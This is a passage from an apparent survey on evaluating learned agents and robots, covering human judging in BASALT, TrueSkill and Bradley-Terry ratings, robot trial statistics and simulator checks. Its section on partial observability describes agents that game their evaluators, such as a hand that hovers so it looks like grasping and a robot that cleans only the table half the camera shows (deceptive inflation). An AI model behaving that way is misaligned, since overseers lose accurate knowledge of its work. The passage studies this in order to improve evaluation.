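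The fitted model allows features to be learned at different speeds and to affect one another. After being fitted to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. Testers could use such predictions, based on an agent's training history, to decide which rival goals to try first. So far the model has worked for one type of network and one training algorithm, in mazes where every goal is a coloured shape. The scores would not reveal a goal of another kind, such as heading for a particular corner.

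## People judging recorded behaviour

The experiments in the previous section used a program to score the intended outcome. For some tasks, nobody knows how to write such a program. If an agent is told to build a house in the style of the village, a program can count blocks and look for a door, but a heap of blocks with a door might pass. Anyone watching a recording would see that the heap is not a house, so researchers ask people to judge these tasks instead.

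### Tasks that are hard to score

The house task comes from BASALT, a competition in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore an open world and build things from blocks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021, *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*) chose tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. They called the difficulties of human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" because any other measure would probably need a formal specification, which these tasks lack.

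They also wanted an environment that doesn't reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that ignores the aim soon dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity score well without ever receiving a reward. A simulated hopping robot that earned the same reward at every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright was most of what it needed to do. A high score in such environments is weak evidence that the agent learned anything from people. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent can survive indefinitely without building a house.

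| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Ties in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop once inside | 3 minutes | 28% |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 31% |
| Animal pen | Build a pen with a gate beside a village house and put at least two animals of one kind in it, without harming the village | 5 minutes | 44% |
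| House | Build a house in the village's style, in a suitable place and without harming the village, then show all its walls and the roof | 12 minutes | 44% |

Competitors trained a separate agent for each task, by almost any method they liked. The organisers then ran the agents in test worlds. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and the organisers withheld the seeds for the test worlds. A judge read the task description and watched videos of two players that had started in the same place in the same world. The form identified them only as the left player and the right player. The judge decided which had done the task better, or declared a tie.

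### From choices to ratings

The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006. It represents what we know about each agent's skill as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is large for a new agent and shrinks as results come in. An agent's performance in a single match also varies around its skill, by an amount β. When agent A beats agent B, μ for A rises and μ for B falls:

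A gains (σ_A² / c) × v and B loses (σ_B² / c) × v, where c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B².

The factor v depends on how surprising the result is. It is close to zero when a strong favourite wins, about 0.8 when the two means are equal, and larger when the underdog wins. (These formulas leave out ties, which pull the two means together.)

With TrueSkill's usual settings, a new agent starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3, and β is 4.2. Suppose it beats an established agent that also has a mean of 25 but a standard deviation of only 0.7. The new agent gains 5.4 points and its standard deviation falls to 6.3, while the established agent loses 0.04 points. Under Elo, the older system from chess, the loser would lose as many points as the winner gained, and the ratings would include no measure of uncertainty. Organisers can also use the uncertainty to choose matches, by showing judges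 the pairs whose result would reduce it most.

In the first competition, judges made thousands of comparisons, and the standard deviation of a submission's rating ended at around 0.7 (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). To combine ratings from the four tasks, the organisers subtracted each task's average rating and divided by the spread of its ratings, or by 1 if the spread was less than 1. Without that minimum, three nearly identical agents rated 25.0, 25.1 and 25.2 would have neighbouring scores 1.2 points apart instead of 0.1.

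The final score is therefore relative to that year's field, so the winning scores of 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022 do not show that agents improved. The score is also an average across tasks, which can hide large differences between them. KAIROS, the 2021 winner, scored 2.81 on the waterfall but was below average on the cave and the house.

### The ratings from 2022

For the second competition, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released the judges' 3,049 comparisons in *BEDD*. The 65 judges spent 273 hours comparing 17 players: thirteen competitors' agents, one baseline that imitated human players, one agent that chose its actions at random, and two people.

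| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

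The judges put both human players well above every agent on every task, and the random player at the bottom. This order is a basic check on the method, because careless judges would not have produced it. However, both human players had helped write *BEDD*, so they knew better than most players what the tasks required.

The gaps between the middle-ranking agents are less certain. With 17 players there are 136 possible pairs, so each pair was compared fewer than six times per task on average. TrueSkill makes up for this by using common opponents. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, A gets a higher rating than B even if nobody has compared the two.

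These ratings describe agents from 2022, and current systems might do far better. To place a new agent on the same scale, a developer can record it in the test worlds and ask people to compare it with the released videos of the old players. Milani and colleagues published the seeds for those worlds with the data, so a developer could now tune an agent to them. A fair test would therefore also need fresh seeds.

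A high rating also does not show that an agent learned from people. GoUp built its houses with hand-written routines for pillars, walls and doors, and used neural networks mainly to move around and recognise things. KAIROS returned in 2022 with an agent that learned from demonstrations and people's preferences, the approach the organisers had hoped to encourage. It scored −0.36, slightly below the imitation baseline. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) discuss this mismatch between the competition's purpose and its ranking in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. To address it, the organisers awarded separate prizes for research, and KAIROS won one.

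### What the judges responded to

Judges also answered six to ten specific questions about each pair of videos and explained their choice in at least 100 characters. For the waterfall task, they said whether each player had made a waterfall and which player chose the better location, took the better picture, moved more efficiently and seemed more human.

The answers show where an agent was weak. GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but it did poorly on every other question, including those on location and picture. Even so, it scored 1.21 on the task, while the next best agent scored 0.43. This suggests that the judges cared more about whether there was a waterfall than about how beautiful it was. Milani and colleagues did not test which answers best predicted the overall choice, so this interpretation is based on only one agent.

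The judges' written reasons support the same conclusion. *BEDD* prints one randomly chosen reason for each of its four tasks, and in at least two cases the judge picked a player that had not done what the description asked. In the waterfall example, the judge preferred a player that had not finished, because the other couldn't even climb the mountain. In the house example, the winner had built a house from the wrong kind of blocks. A paired comparison shows which attempt was better, but both may have failed. The answers to the yes-or-no questions are better evidence of whether an agent completed the task.

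Scores on a single question can also mislead. Milani and colleagues expect the random player to do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, since a player that achieves nothing seldom damages anything. They recommend checking the random player's scores to see whether judges are answering sensibly.

Human verdicts come without reasons, and asking judges specific questions partly remedies this. Their answers revealed weaknesses in GoUp that a count of waterfalls would have missed. But the judges answered the questions before making their overall choice, and the instructions said that the questions might help them decide, so the questions may have shaped the verdicts they were supposed to explain. Judges may also rely on things nobody asks about, as the competition proposal concedes. Human-likeness may be one of them. In 2021, a separate round of judging asked only which agent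 behaved more like a person, and KAIROS won that too, either because competent play looks human or because judges reward play that looks human.

Shah and colleagues consider this kind of bias a minor problem for a competition, because entrants should be aiming at whatever the judges reward. That argument doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an agent did what was asked. Shah and colleagues accept that in real applications, someone would have to check that the judges' verdicts correspond to real value.

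To keep out careless answers, the organisers admitted only workers who had a long record of accepted work and had passed a short test on Minecraft. They also read the written reasons and removed 417 answers, about one in eight, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. Milani and colleagues say much of this filtering was possible because of the written reasons. Ties fell from 80 percent in 2021 to between 28 and 44 percent in 2022, but we can't attribute the fall to better judging because the agents had also changed, and the 2021 judges were a small group of contractors.

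### Rating against a written description

With a rating scale, unlike a paired comparison, people can give the lowest mark to both agents if both ignore the instruction. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) used such a scale to compare two ways of having a language model turn instructions into reward functions. Each agent had a high-level policy that chose the next subtask and a low-level policy that carried it out.

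In the "flat" method, the reward depended only on the current state and action. The "hierarchical" method had a separate reward for choosing subtasks, which could depend on the previous subtask. This matters for an instruction such as "deliver all the supplies of one type before switching to another", because the reward has to depend on what the agent delivered last, and the state did not include that.

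Thirty people recruited online watched videos of the trained agents, half of them in a rescue game and half in a cooking game. They read the requirements and rated how well each agent followed them, from 1 (least aligned) to 5 (most aligned). They didn't know which method had produced each agent. In the rescue game, the hierarchical agents averaged 4.64 overall and the flat agents averaged 3.46.

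Qian and colleagues had also written exact scoring rules for each requirement, so their results allow a rare comparison between people's scores and a program's. The table shows the share of agents that got the maximum score from the program and the share that got a 5 from every judge.

| Requirement | Method | Average rating | Maximum from the program | A 5 from every judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
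| Finish one type of supply before switching | Hierarchical | 4.76 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| | Flat | 2.42 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | Hierarchical | Similar to flat | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| | Flat | Similar to hierarchical | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Chop the vegetables in the given order | Hierarchical | 4.47 | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| | Flat | 1.70 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

People's ratings and the program's results matched on which method was better for the two requirements about order, but matched less closely on how many agents were faultless. This may only be because unanimity is hard to reach. If each of 15 judges independently gave a faultless agent a 5 with probability 0.97, all 15 would do so for only 63 percent of faultless agents. The danger zones may also have been harder to judge by eye, since a brief step into one is easier to miss than the wrong vegetable on the chopping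 board.

These requirements are precise enough for a program to check, so the agreement doesn't show how well people would judge something like "in the village's style". The judges also saw only agents that had completed the basic task, so someone choosing between the methods would need to know how often each one's agents fail altogether. Hierarchical rewards did better on that measure too.

Researchers still rely on people to judge recorded behaviour. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had 57 people rate simulated robots on 19 tasks described in ordinary language, including a handstand by a robot gorilla. In their method, a language model designs a reference movement and a reward, watches the trained robot, and revises either or both. This method received an average rating of 3.97. A version that never revised the movement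 averaged 3.60, and one that had no reference movement and revised only the reward averaged 2.10.

Li and colleagues asked their raters both whether the robot complied with the task and how well it carried it out, but report only one average for each method and robot. A robot that moves gracefully but does the wrong thing could therefore get the same average as a clumsy one that follows the instructions. They also measured some behaviour directly. On walking tasks, for example, robots trained with the full method strayed least from a straight line and slipped least. These measurements support the raters' preference, but they cover only a small part of what the instructions asked for. For the robot ostrich, raters slightly preferred the version with the fixed movement (4.04 against 3.99).

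### Whose judgement counts

BASALT's organisers could divide the work among 65 strangers because any Minecraft player can recognise a cave. But only the person concerned can say directly whether a robot's movements make them feel safe. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied this with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen, filmed from above and from the user's position, and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced what it was doing.

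Paired comparison worked badly here. A full set needed 153 comparisons, but participants had completed only about 41 after 30 minutes, when the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. At that rate, the full set would have taken almost two hours. Participants took about four minutes to complete a questionnaire and about six to describe their reactions in their own words. They found free description much less tiring than comparison.

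Shankar and colleagues wanted the full set because preferences can depend on context in ways that a single ranking cannot capture. A person may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but still dislike a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. Preferences can also form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. TrueSkill ranks every agent on one scale, so it cannot represent a circle, however many comparisons people make.

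The researchers used language models to turn each participant's description into rules for the robot, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from one side. A second language model chose among ten candidate sets of rules, and was told to check only their structure and ignore the clinical reasoning. Occupational therapists then assessed the resulting policies and found them safe and faithful to the users' preferences. These policies were decision trees and involved no reinforcement learning, but a trained policy would raise the same question of who should judge it.

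Each of these judges could reach a different verdict on the same robot without making a mistake. A set of rules can be correctly formed but unsuitable for the patient. A therapist may consider a slow approach appropriate for someone with a spinal cord injury, while the patient finds it irritating. The therapists' approval is good evidence that the rules match what users said, as a clinician would understand it. Finding out whether users would be happy with a robot that follows those rules requires asking them.

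### What the camera leaves out

All these judges can assess only what the recording shows. The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object came from work on learning rewards from people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. People compare pairs of short clips, a neural network learns a reward function that predicts their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. When evaluators mistake hovering for grasping, the network learns to reward hovering, and the agent does more of it.

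OpenAI described the hand when it announced the method, and reported that adding thick white lines to the scene fixed the problem by helping evaluators judge depth. This is a single case, with no count of how often the hand misled people before or after the change.

Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed the general problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that a judge who sees only part of a situation forms a belief about the rest and rates the agent on that belief. Training then maximises the return the judge believes the agent earned. Suppose a robot has to clean a table. Each half is worth 5 points when fully clean, and the camera shows only the near half. The judge always assumes that a half she can't see is half clean, worth 2.5 points.

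| What the robot does | True value | Value the judge believes |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans 80 percent of each half | 8 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 |
| Cleans 70 percent of each half, then turns the table to show the far side | 7 | 7 |
| Cleans all of the near half and ignores the far half | 5 | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 |

The judge ranks the three in the reverse of their true order. For any behaviour, the value she believes it has equals its true value plus any overestimate minus any underestimate. So if she rates a policy highest when it isn't the best, she must either overestimate it more than she overestimates the best policy, or underestimate it less.

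Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, and the robot that ignores the far half is an example. In the second, which they call overjustification, the agent gives up some real value to make its good work visible, as the robot that turns the table does. Neither requires an intention to deceive, because training selects whatever behaviour the judge rates highly.

A second camera would solve the problem with the table. If that is impossible, the training method can account for what the judge could see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values from her choices, but in other cases no amount of feedback is enough. If the robot in the example could not turn the table, the judge would believe the same thing about the hidden half whatever the robot did, so her choices would not show how much she cares about it.

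BASALT's judges had a similar restriction, because the videos showed only the player's own view. The instructions for the house task dealt with this by requiring the player to turn around at the end so that every wall and the roof were visible. This takes time the player could have spent building, but judges don't have to guess what the back of the house looks like. It can't reveal damage to the village that happened outside the player's view.

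Better footage does not help if the comparisons contain too little information. In 2021, a BASALT team called NotYourRL trained a reward network on pairs of clips. The team did not have time to collect human judgements, so a program chose the better clip in each pair. It always ranked human players above the agent, the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The network predicted the program's choice more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards produced no visible improvement. A network can separate human play from an agent's clumsy play without learning what makes a good waterfall. The team expected human judgements to work better but did not try them.

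### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

A judge who sees everything an agent did may still not know what its goal is. Anyone watching the CoinRun agent on ordinary levels would have concluded that its goal was to reach the coin. Some researchers hope that explanations of an agent's decisions will help judges identify its goal, and Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*.

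Researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, where the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each agent had a different reward function. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly. One hundred people then each answered four questions for each type of explanation. In each question, they saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision and picked that agent's goal from the four.

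| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and people did better than that for all four goals only with the video. The forecast's advantage came from the agent that was trying to die. That agent expected negative rewards and the others expected positive ones, so people could identify it from the sign alone. For the other three goals, people with the forecast did about as well as guessing.

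Even with the video, people recognised the agent that was trying to die only 45 percent of the time. In almost all the other cases, they thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. When they had only the description of the next action, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct for only 100 of the 400. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is playing sensibly. If so, human judges will be worst at spotting agents with goals no reasonable person would have given them, which are the agents that most need attention.

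People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, although with the video, confident answers were more often correct. With the description of the next action, people who felt very confident were right 21 percent of the time. Participants rated that description almost as helpful as the video for understanding the agent's goal (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), although it led to far fewer correct answers. Two earlier studies that asked different questions about agents with different rewards also found high confidence and poor performance. Users may therefore tell a developer that an explanation helped them when it did not.

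The results might improve with better materials. Some participants said that the explanations or the task confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. The agents also made mistakes, so their behaviour did not always fit their goals. On the other hand, the task was easier than examining an unfamiliar agent, because participants chose from a list of four goals that always included the right one. The most successful explanation was a recording of behaviour, but the study had no group that only watched the agents play, so we can't tell whether it or any other explanation is better than ordinary footage.

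## Trials on physical robots and their simulated substitutes

Every trial on a physical robot takes up a researcher's time, wears the machine a little and may break something. No two trials start from exactly the same state, whereas a researcher can restart a video game from the same state repeatedly. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 for each setting. Trials are slow because somebody has to put the objects back after each one and large policies take a long time to compute their actions.

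Most of the robots in this section learned without a reward function, by imitating people who operated them remotely. The tests depend only on how the robot behaves, so they apply equally to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### What a body changes

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two policies that fold a T-shirt with a pair of robot arms. Each policy made five attempts from each of five starting arrangements. One succeeded in 72 percent of its attempts and the other in 80 percent. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who happened to give one policy the easy arrangements and the other the hard ones would have found a large difference between two policies that are about equally good.

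After the laboratory was reorganised, the team retested one of these policies from four of the same arrangements. It had succeeded there in 13 of 20 attempts, but now it failed in all eight. If its true success rate had still been 65 percent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. The policy was the same, so something in the room had probably changed, such as the lighting or the position of a camera.

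Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend laying a photograph of an earlier starting scene over the live camera image, so that each trial starts from a similar arrangement. They also recommend alternating between policies within one session, so that worn grippers and fading daylight affect both about equally, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running.

Even people standing next to a robot can disagree about whether it succeeded. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down on the table and tip it over. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. The researchers advise writing the success criterion before the trials, in enough detail to settle cases like the tipped cup, and having someone other than its author apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps.

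A camera records neither force nor the firmness of a grip, so some requirements need other sensors. In another of their tasks, an arm had to push a bowl of artificial fruit across a table, preferably without touching the table itself. A sensor on the end of the arm gave a reading of about 20 in free air and more than 500 in contact with something. The team combined this reading with the arm's height z in a formula of signal temporal logic:

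G((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25))

The formula requires the arm's height to be above 0.25 whenever the arm is touching something. The logic also scores each attempt by how far it was from breaking the rule. Attempts in which the arm pushed the bowl scored around zero, while those in which it touched nothing scored about 80, because the contact reading could have risen from 20 to 100 before the height mattered. The highest scores therefore went to attempts in which the robot missed the bowl, just as a light that never comes on satisfied the blinking-light formula in Greenman and colleagues' study. A tester needs a second rule that requires the robot to push the bowl.

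A robot can also reach the right end state while behaving unsafely along the way, as Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of research on robot manipulation. The hazards they list include excessive force, jamming and damage to objects. Some errors do no harm until much later in a task. For example, a robot that mistakes a glass bowl for a plastic one may carry it safely, then break it by stacking a pan on top.

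Rare damage is hard to rule out by trials alone. To be 95 percent confident that a robot breaks something in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a breakage, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After only 20 clean attempts, the robot could still plausibly break something in about one attempt in seven.

### Two robots with the same success rate

Many papers on robot learning report a success rate and little else. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to also report the definition of success, the number and timing of the trials, the starting conditions, and how these relate to the training data. They also ask for a statistical analysis, measures of partial progress and movement quality, and a description of how the robot failed.

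In one example, a two-armed robot had to pick up an energy bar and place it on a wooden tray. Two policies each made two attempts from ten starting arrangements, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on the tray at the end | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Main failure | Missed the bar or dropped it too soon (6 of 7 failures) | Picked up the bar, then moved away from the tray or put the bar elsewhere (all 6 failures) |
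| Movement in successful attempts | Less smooth | Smoother |

The two policies had similar success rates but failed in different ways. Policy A mostly failed at gripping the bar, while policy B picked it up every time but sometimes didn't take it to the tray. B's failures look more like goal misgeneralization than A's do, although six failures are too few to show that B was trying to take the bar somewhere else. A tester could find out by moving the tray and recording where the bar ends up.

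The success criterion in this test ignored collisions with other objects, so a robot that knocked something over on its way to the tray would still have been counted as successful.

### What twenty trials can settle

A difference of one success in twenty obviously proves nothing, but a difference of three is not much better. Suppose one robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts and another in 17. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For a share p of successes in n attempts, its limits are

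(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval is 48 to 85 percent for the first robot and 64 to 95 percent for the second, so both could have a true success rate of 75 percent.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the robots is statistically significant, so testing the difference directly is safer. By Fisher's exact test, if two equally good robots had 31 successes between them, a split at least as uneven as 14 and 17 would occur about 45 percent of the time, so these results do not establish which robot is better. A tester needs about 120 attempts with each robot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70 and 85 percent at the usual 5 percent level. At three minutes per attempt, including the reset, the 240 attempts take twelve hours.

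Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a Bayesian calculation of the probability that one policy is better than another. One of their policies for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts, and another in 11 of 17. Assuming at the start that all success rates were equally likely, they estimated a probability of 0.11 that the second policy was better. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that the first was better, so readers can learn very little from a percentage reported without the number of attempts.

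### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Running a few more trials after an unclear result and repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the risk of a false discovery, because each new look at the data is another occasion on which chance results could cross the threshold. When Snyder, Hancock and their co-authors simulated a standard test applied repeatedly in this way, its error rate exceeded the stated 5 percent.

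Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets on the new policy. The tester starts with 1 unit of evidence. After each pair of trials, one with the new policy and one with the old, she multiplies the evidence by

1 + ξ × (score of new policy − score of old policy)

Both scores and the size of the bet, ξ, lie between 0 and 1. A program sets ξ before each pair of trials using the earlier results. The tester stops and declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the risk of error she accepts. For a risk of 5 percent, the threshold is 20.

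With ξ fixed at 0.5 and every trial scored 0 or 1, the evidence grows by half when only the new policy succeeds and halves when only the old one does. If both succeed or both fail, it stays the same. Eight wins for the new policy, with no losses, bring the evidence to 25.6 and end the test. If the new policy is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the evidence does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it.

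In 2025, Snyder and colleagues introduced a different sequential test, STEP, for trials that are scored as success or failure and whose maximum number is fixed in advance. They applied it to two towel-folding policies that succeeded in 56 and 92 percent of 50 attempts each. STEP distinguished the policies using the first 19 attempts with each. But when two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 percent of attempts, STEP could not distinguish them after 100 attempts with each. Sequential testing saves the most trials when one policy is much better than the other, and small differences still take many trials to detect.

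These guarantees also assume that every trial comes from the same distribution of conditions, so they no longer hold if someone reorganises the laboratory halfway through the trials.

### Credit for part of the task

When two policies are compared on trials scored only as pass or fail, a pair of failures gives no evidence about which policy is better, even if one robot nearly finished and the other never moved. Partial credit takes that difference into account. To measure the benefit, the N-SCORE paper reanalysed existing trials of five tasks that compared a policy with broad earlier training to one trained from scratch. The original plan was for 50 attempts per policy on each task, or 500 in all.

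| Scoring and test | Attempts needed | Tasks decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 500 | – |
| Success or failure, with STEP | 376 | 2 of 5 |
| Partial credit, with N-SCORE | 286 | 4 of 5 |

An older sequential method needed only 260 attempts when they were scored with partial credit, so the reduction in attempts came from the scoring and not from N-SCORE in particular.

In the apple-cutting task, partial credit separated the policies after 29 attempts each, while success or failure had not separated them after 50. However, the partial-credit result shows only that one policy gets further on average, not that it finishes more often. For example, a robot that always completes exactly five of six steps never finishes the task, but its average score is 0.83, higher than the 0.70 of a robot that completes all six steps in 70 percent of attempts and none in the rest.

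In the pancake task, a third policy picked up its spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts, but served it in only four. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that the overall success rate of 17 percent doesn't show how much this policy can do. A developer can tell from the partial scores that the remaining problem is lifting the pancake, but a user who wants to know whether the robot can serve one still needs the overall rate.

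### Testing in many places at once

A policy meant for many household tasks needs a wider test than one laboratory can offer, and reproducing identical scenes in many laboratories is impractical. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, therefore let evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks. Only the two policies under comparison have to start from closely matching conditions. A comparison has five steps:

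1. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator their network addresses but not their names.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction for the robot.
3. She runs the first policy until it finishes or runs out of time, restores the scene, and runs the second.
4. She gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which she preferred, and explains why in her own words.
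5. Her answers go to the server with the recordings.

Evaluators at seven institutions made 612 comparisons of seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm. People earn credits by evaluating others' policies and can use them to get comparisons of their own policies elsewhere.

Atreya and colleagues started with the Bradley-Terry model to rank policies from evaluators' preferences. Like TrueSkill, the model assigns each competitor a hidden ability. It calculates the probability that one competitor beats another from their two abilities, using the formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices. But in RoboArena the task changes from one comparison to the next. If the task is so hard that both robots fail, or so easy that both succeed, the evaluator's preference is weak evidence of which policy is better.

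The extended model sorts comparisons into several types of task, which the fitting procedure infers from the preferences alone. For each type, the probability that A wins is

σ(θ_A + ψ_A − τ) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B − τ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is a policy's general ability, τ is the difficulty of the type of task, and ψ is how much better or worse the policy does on that type than expected from its general ability. We can read the product as the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails.

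Suppose policy A has an ability of 1, policy B has an ability of 0, and both values of ψ are zero. On a task of difficulty 0, A wins with probability 0.37 and B with probability 0.13. Otherwise, both succeed or both fail. On a task of difficulty 4, the probabilities of winning fall to 0.05 for A and 0.02 for B. The odds in A's favour are about 2.7 to 1 on both tasks, so difficulty alone changes only how often one policy clearly wins. The ψ terms allow B to be the favourite on some types of task even though A is better in general.

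### Was the distributed test more accurate?

To check the rankings, Atreya and colleagues needed a more accurate ranking for comparison. After each comparison of two policies, they asked the evaluator to run the other five on the same task and score their progress. The average scores from all 4,284 attempts gave what they call an oracle ranking. They compared it with the rankings from the 612 preferences and from a conventional centralised test, in which each policy made 44 attempts on 17 standard tasks.

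RoboArena's rankings agreed with the oracle better than the centralised test did, and the ranking model that included task difficulty agreed best. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Atreya and colleagues conclude that varied scenes matter more than tight standardisation when policies are supposed to work anywhere.

The comparison favours RoboArena, though, because the oracle used the same scenes, tasks and evaluators as the preferences did. The comparison shows that a sample of paired comparisons can replace running every policy on those tasks. To find out which test better predicts how a robot performs in a new kitchen, researchers would have to try the policies on tasks that neither test had used.

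Preferences and progress scores also measure different things. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. Some users will care how a robot moves, but a robot that moves confidently has not necessarily done more of what they asked. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

They did not test what would happen if evaluators answered carelessly or dishonestly, or if developers tuned their policies to the ranking. The free choice of tasks also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single change, such as a new camera angle, so smaller controlled tests remain better for that purpose.

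### A winner that may not be good enough

Seven policies form 21 pairs, so some are likely to end up in the wrong order by chance. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed RoboArena's data with a method that limits the probability of any wrong ordering to 10 percent. The simplest way is to allow each pair an error risk of about half a percent, but such strict tests need a lot of data. AnyRank also starts by dividing the risk among the pairs, but when it settles one pair, it reassigns that pair's share to the undecided ones. It compares each pair with N-SCORE, so a tester can stop at any time and keep a partial ranking.

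RoboArena had by then collected 5,106 attempts with the seven policies. From best to worst, their average progress was 45.9, 43.0, 42.8, 41.9, 40.3, 35.0 and 5.1 percent. AnyRank could not separate the first five, but it placed all of them above the sixth, and the sixth above the seventh. A variant that tests pairs in a fixed order separated the first policy from the fifth, but could not separate the second, third and fourth from the sixth.

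The Bradley-Terry model on RoboArena's public leaderboard always produces a complete ranking. As the number of attempts grew from 2,450 to 5,106, the policies in second and third place swapped places, as did those in fourth and fifth. Badithela and colleagues call some of the model's orderings incorrect. Their own ranking uses progress scores while the leaderboard uses evaluators' preferences, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a difference of a place or two on the leaderboard is not a good reason to choose one of those policies over another.

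Even with a correct ranking, we would not know whether the best policy is good enough to use. The top-ranked policy completed less than half of the average task. Evaluators can also choose harder tasks as robots improve, which keeps the comparison informative but means that a progress score of 46 percent can reflect different levels of ability in different years.

Whether a robot is good enough depends on its success rate at the job and on what happens when it fails. A tester has to set the required rate in advance and measure the policy against it. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts give a Wilson interval of 84 to 100 percent, so they would not establish that the true success rate is at least 90 percent.

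### Judging a simulator

Simulated trials cost little to run and can start from the same conditions each time. A conventional simulator calculates the movements of a robot and its surroundings from physical rules that programmers wrote. A learned video model, often called a world model, takes a starting image and a series of robot actions and generates a video of what would happen next. Either is useful as a test only if its results match those of real trials, which researchers usually check with two measures.

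The Pearson correlation measures how closely real and simulated success rates follow a rising straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the errors in the ranking are. For each policy i, it finds the largest real difference from any policy j that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to i. It then averages these over all K policies:

(1/K) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ|, counting only wrongly ordered pairs

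where s is the real success rate. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 60, 50 and 20 percent, and simulated rates of 40, 45 and 10 percent. The simulator has reversed the first two, which really differ by 0.10. The violation is 0.10 for each of them and 0 for the third, so the average is 0.067. The correlation is 0.93, even though a developer who relied on the simulator would have picked the wrong policy.

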